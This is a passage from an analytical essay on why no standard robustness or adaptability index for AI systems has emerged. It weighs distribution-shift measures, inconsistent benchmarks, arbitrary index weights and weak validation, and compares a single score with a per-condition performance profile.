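- what the auditor is assessing, such as a model or the whole system
- the behaviour it must maintain, with a criterion for passing
- the conditions under which it must do so

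In the running example, a developer might claim that the classifier correctly classifies at least 75% of adult patients at hospital 2 with the current scanner. If a test on 1,000 patients finds 78% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the result supports the claim. With 100 patients, the margin is about 8 points, and the true accuracy could easily be below 75%. Even the larger test would not support a claim about children, a third hospital or next year's scanner.

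The scope also determines what access the auditor needs. To check the claim above, the auditor only needs to run the classifier on labelled scans and observe its answers. To find out whether the test scans were also in the training data, the auditor would normally need the provider's records. The auditor may also have to repeat the assessment, because changes to the data, model or surroundings can make old evidence unreliable.

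The table compares what the various documents and programmes specify:

| | Process and documentation | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience measures, control of feedback loops, accuracy stated in the instructions | Provider chooses | "Appropriate", with no number |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Methods for assessing neural networks | Depends on the method | User sets it |
| ARIA and CoRIx | Three kinds of testing, with results shown as a tree | Risk score from 0 to 10 | None |
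| NIST AI 800-4 | Six categories of monitoring | None | None |
| TEVV-Athlon draft | Four stages for designing an evaluation | User chooses | No standard one |
| FDA change control plan | Planned changes, test methods, benefits and risks | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Explicit claim, evidence and limits of the conclusion | Set for each claim | Set for each claim |

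CoRIx is the only entry with a single prescribed score, and none of the entries sets a numerical pass mark for all systems. The FDA's plans come closest to a binding threshold, but each plan applies to only one device.

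## Why has no robustness or adaptability index become standard?

A regulator who wanted to prescribe a single robustness score would find many candidates but no agreement on any of them. Some obstacles come from the measurements themselves, and others from how researchers choose tests and check results.

### Shifts have no common unit of size

To say that one system withstands more change than another, a tester needs to know how large each change is. The amount of noise added to a picture is a poor measure of this, because the same noise can make one picture much harder to read than another. Suppose a tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels to two X-rays. A fracture that differs from the surrounding bone by 150 levels stays visible, but a faint shadow that differs from the lung by 10 levels may disappear. The mean corruption error avoids this problem by using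 AlexNet's errors as the unit of difficulty.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that testing only part of the range of noise levels can also bias estimates of robustness. With the full range, the gap between people and networks was larger than earlier tests had suggested, especially for blur.

Another option is to calculate a statistical distance between the old and new data. For two sets of numbers of the same size, the *Wasserstein-1 distance* is the average gap between them after sorting each set from lowest to highest. If a road sensor counts 100, 200, 300 and 400 vehicles in successive quarter-hours on one day and 600, 700, 800 and 900 on another, the distance is 500. If the second day's counts are instead 400, 300, 200 and 100, the distance is 0 because both days have the same numbers, even though traffic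 now falls instead of rising.

Some forecasting models cope easily with the first change. They subtract the average m(x) of the recent readings x, divide by the standard deviation s(x), make a prediction with a network g, and then reverse the first two steps:

f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x)

Adding a constant b to every reading raises m(x) by b and leaves the network's input unchanged. The forecast therefore rises by b, and the error stays the same however large b is.

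Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two models of this kind, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine shifts in three traffic datasets. These are the results for one dataset, with distances in vehicles per quarter-hour:

| Change | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| Some sensors to others | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
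| Peak to off-peak hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The smallest shift was the only one that increased forecast error, though for TimesFM the increase may be due to chance. Across all nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47. Two other measures of distance did no better.

Nine shifts are too few to show that larger distances go with *smaller* errors (p = 0.20). The correlation also vanished when Bishi and colleagues allowed for differences in difficulty by comparing each model with a simple historical average. Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on the error measure. In the largest shift in the table, to off-peak hours when there were fewer vehicles to count, Chronos-2's average error fell by a third but its relative error rose by 63%.

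Bishi and colleagues also cite a study of separate datasets that found a correlation above 0.60 between distance and error. Distance may therefore give a rough warning when datasets differ widely, but it poorly predicts which changes within one deployment will do damage. *MASH-Bench* (2026), which compares four collections of records on mass shootings, suggests that distance alone does not explain why transfer failed for one of them.

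Some distances aren't proportional to the change in the data. One example is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the traffic data of *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025), the test data differed from the training data by 12% at a distance of 0.02, and by only twice as much at 0.12, six times the distance.

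A unit based on lost performance would follow difficulty more closely, but it would need labels and a reference model, and it would change whenever testers replaced that model. Distances between unlabelled inputs need neither, but testers cannot infer accuracy from them without further assumptions.

### Studies rarely use the same tests

Researchers could do without a unit for the size of a shift if they all tested their systems on the same shifts. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) checked how much the tests overlap in research on *probes*, small models that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct. Of the 16 papers they list, all published since 2024, 13 tested probes on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and no two of those used the same combination of OOD datasets.

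Stacey and colleagues report that 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift, though their list appears to show six of the 13, or 46%. They also found that 61% did not compare against a strong trained probe, and 46% did not compare against a strong method that needs no training.

They then trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them under shared conditions. The score is 1 if a method orders answers perfectly from most to least reliable, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table gives average scores for short answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Each column shows what data the method was trained on:

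| Method | Same dataset as the test | Nine other datasets | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last method uses the probability that the language model gave to its own answer, so it needs no training and its score never changes. HUQ-SATMD would rank first in a paper that used nine other datasets for training and last in a paper that used a single dataset for the same task, and both rankings would be correct for the test used.

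The lack of a unit is a problem here too. Stacey and colleagues meant to order the columns from the mildest shift to the strongest, but both trained methods did worse in the third column than in the fourth. They acknowledge that their settings mix several factors, such as the variety of the data and the length of the answers.

Rankings of AI agents can also change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge that grades the results, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Inconsistent terms make comparison even harder. For example, resilience has two opposite definitions.

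### Weights and thresholds have no agreed basis

Even if every researcher used the same tests, someone would have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose three invented classifiers move from their old hospital to three new ones:

| Classifier | Old hospital | New hospitals | Average drop | Ratio | Worst case | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 96% | 95%, 91%, 66% | 12 points | 0.875 | 66% | 9 weeks |
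| Weak | 70% | 65%, 60%, 55% | 10 points | 0.857 | 55% | 2 weeks |
| Even | 90% | 79%, 75%, 74% | 14 points | 0.844 | 74% | 4 weeks |

Recovery time is how long a classifier must train on local data before its average accuracy is within 2 points of its old level. Each measure gives a different ranking:

- **Drop:** weak, uneven, even
- **Ratio:** uneven, weak, even
- **Worst case:** even, uneven, weak
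- **Recovery time:** weak, even, uneven

The weak classifier recovers first partly because it has so little to regain. If the target were 85% for everyone, it might never recover.

An index could convert the ratio, the worst case and the recovery time to a scale from 0, for the worst of the three classifiers, to 1, for the best, and then average them. The winner depends on the weights:

| Weights for ratio, worst case and recovery | Uneven | Weak | Even |
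|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.53 | 0.47 | **0.57** |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | **0.64** | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.32 | **0.68** | 0.63 |

Even with fixed weights, rankings can still change, because the scale depends on which systems are compared. Suppose a fourth classifier takes 30 weeks to recover and falls between the others on the other two measures. Nine weeks then counts as a fast recovery. With equal weights, the uneven classifier's score rises to 0.78 and the even one's to only 0.64, so their order reverses even though neither classifier's results have changed.

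Anyone designing an index must also choose which score counts as zero. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) uses the AUC to measure how well models for predicting suicide attempts perform as they age. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who attempted suicide than to a random patient who did not, so guessing at random would score 0.5. Suppose a current model has an AUC of 0.80 and an older one has 0.74. The loss of 0.06 is 7.5% of the current model's AUC, but the paper divides by the amount by which that AUC exceeds chance, 0.30, which makes the loss 20%.

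Published indices settle such questions by judgement. In their study of agents, Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness with equal weights. They call choices of this kind subjective and suggest that users may want other weights. They leave safety out of the average because it could hide rare disasters, and report it separately:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

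Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits one serious violation in 100 tasks, such as wrongly deleting a customer database, scores 0.99, while an agent that commits minor violations in ten of 100 tasks scores 0.975. The formula therefore rates the first agent as safer, so even the separate score can hide a rare disaster.

### Few measures have faced a test in use

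A good index should predict which systems will fail after release. To check this, researchers would score systems before release and compare the scores with recorded failures in use. They would need many systems, because with only ten, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They would also need some low-scoring systems, which developers may never release.

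Most available evidence comes from archived data. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) describes how four standard types of model decline in quality with time since training, using data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compares a wider range of models on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. Each model was trained on all data up to a set date and tested on earlier and later periods. The types of model with the highest in-distribution accuracy tended to deteriorate fastest. Large pre-trained models in which only a small final part was retrained started with lower accuracy and declined more gradually.

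A held-out score would therefore have predicted the rate of decline poorly. It could still have predicted later accuracy well, because a model that starts with a large lead can lose more accuracy than another and still be more accurate. Archived data is also only a substitute for actual use, where people react to a system's output and correct some of its mistakes.

There is less evidence about products on the market. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of 100 commercial radiology AI products, many of which lacked rigorous scientific validation.

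The problem extends well beyond robustness. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They looked for signs of *construct validity*, meaning that a test measures the concept it claims to measure:

| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
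| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The first figure is generous because it includes articles that only argued that their design reflected what users want. Where articles defined the concept they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers benchmarks of every kind, so it does not show how often robustness indices in particular go unchecked.

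Without records of failures, researchers can still apply two weaker checks. Tests of the same concept should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and tests of different concepts should give less similar ones (*discriminant validity*). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these checks as the core of construct validity in its original form.

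Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, which is supposed to measure social bias, had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

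Weak agreement between two benchmarks makes their average hard to interpret. It does not prove that either benchmark is invalid, because the two can define a concept in different but reasonable ways. The same difficulty applies to robustness, since Taori and colleagues found weak correlations between different kinds of it.

### A better score without a more reliable system

In Corso and colleagues' results for more than 500 image models, almost every change to training that the team tried improved only one metric at a time. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped under mild shifts but did not clearly improve calibration. A policy summary published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) infers from this that properties nobody measured, such as performance in practice, might not improve either. It concludes that a single technical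 specification for reliability would be a mistake.

An index that averages several measures can rise without the system becoming more accurate under new conditions. For example, if a classifier's calibration score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, an index with five equally weighted parts goes up by 0.06, even if the classifier makes as many mistakes at a new hospital as before.

Bishi and colleagues trained a traffic model called Graph WaveNet on weekdays only and then gave it the same kind of normalisation as Chronos-2. This made its forecasts worse but narrowed the gap between its weekday and weekend errors from 43% to 26%, which on its own would suggest better robustness. Its average weekend error rose from 24.7 to 27.9 vehicles per quarter-hour, and its weekday error must have risen even more for the gap to narrow. They also gave Chronos-2 a component that adapts to recent data, which reduced its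 loss by 13.1% on weekdays but increased it by 8.3% on weekends.

A system's score can rise without any change to the system. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors. When they removed the faulty tasks, predictability and safety scores improved for almost all agents. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

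The published version of their study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and its results fit CSET's argument fairly well. Calibration improved noticeably over that time, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

CSET's inference about unmeasured properties is weaker than its evidence about measured ones, because five metrics can be unrelated to one another while one of them predicts performance in practice very well. In an important exception to the pattern, starting from a pre-trained model improved all the reliability metrics and only slightly reduced in-distribution accuracy, so a single index would have led developers to a better method. According to CSET, however, the index was higher mainly because robustness improved, which developers could see only from the separate scores.

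### One number or a profile

The best argument for a shared index is that without one, sellers can choose their own measure. The maker of the uneven classifier can advertise the best ratio, the maker of the weak one the smallest drop, and the maker of the even one the best worst case. All three can truthfully claim to sell the most robust product. A common formula would stop this, even if its weights were arbitrary.

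A single number is also easier to use. Rabanser and colleagues' twelve metrics, applied to 15 models on two benchmarks, produce 360 numbers, which few buyers or regulators would want to read. Combining them into an overall score made it possible to see that reliability was improving slowly. Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures of one concept can be useful when none is adequate alone.

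But a regulator can stop sellers from choosing the most flattering measure just by making them all report the same tests. The results can stay separate, in a profile that lists the system's performance under each shift. A hospital could then set minimum requirements, such as at least 70% accuracy at every new site and recovery within six weeks. Of the three invented classifiers, only the even one meets both requirements, and the hospital doesn't have to decide how many weeks of recovery are worth one point of accuracy.

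Someone still has to judge what the minimum requirements should be, and the law does not yet set them. If 60% accuracy and recovery within ten weeks were enough, the uneven classifier would qualify too. But a hospital can defend such limits by pointing to the harm that wrong diagnoses and delays would do to its patients. It would find it much harder to justify giving recovery time a weight of 25%.

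Developers can train for the tests in a profile, just as they can for those in an index. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can game reliability metrics and treat high scores as enough to justify deployment. But in a profile, a large gain on one easy test cannot make up for a failure on another.

A single number has a clear meaning when all its parts use the same unit and the weights reflect how often each condition occurs. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of scans from an old scanner, 78% from a new one and 60% from a mobile unit. A hospital that gets 70% of its scans from the old scanner, 20% from the new one and 10% from the mobile unit can expect an accuracy of 84.6%. A rural clinic that gets 20%, 20% and 60% from the same sources can expect 69.6%. Each could calculate its own figure from the three published accuracies, but neither could use the other's figure.
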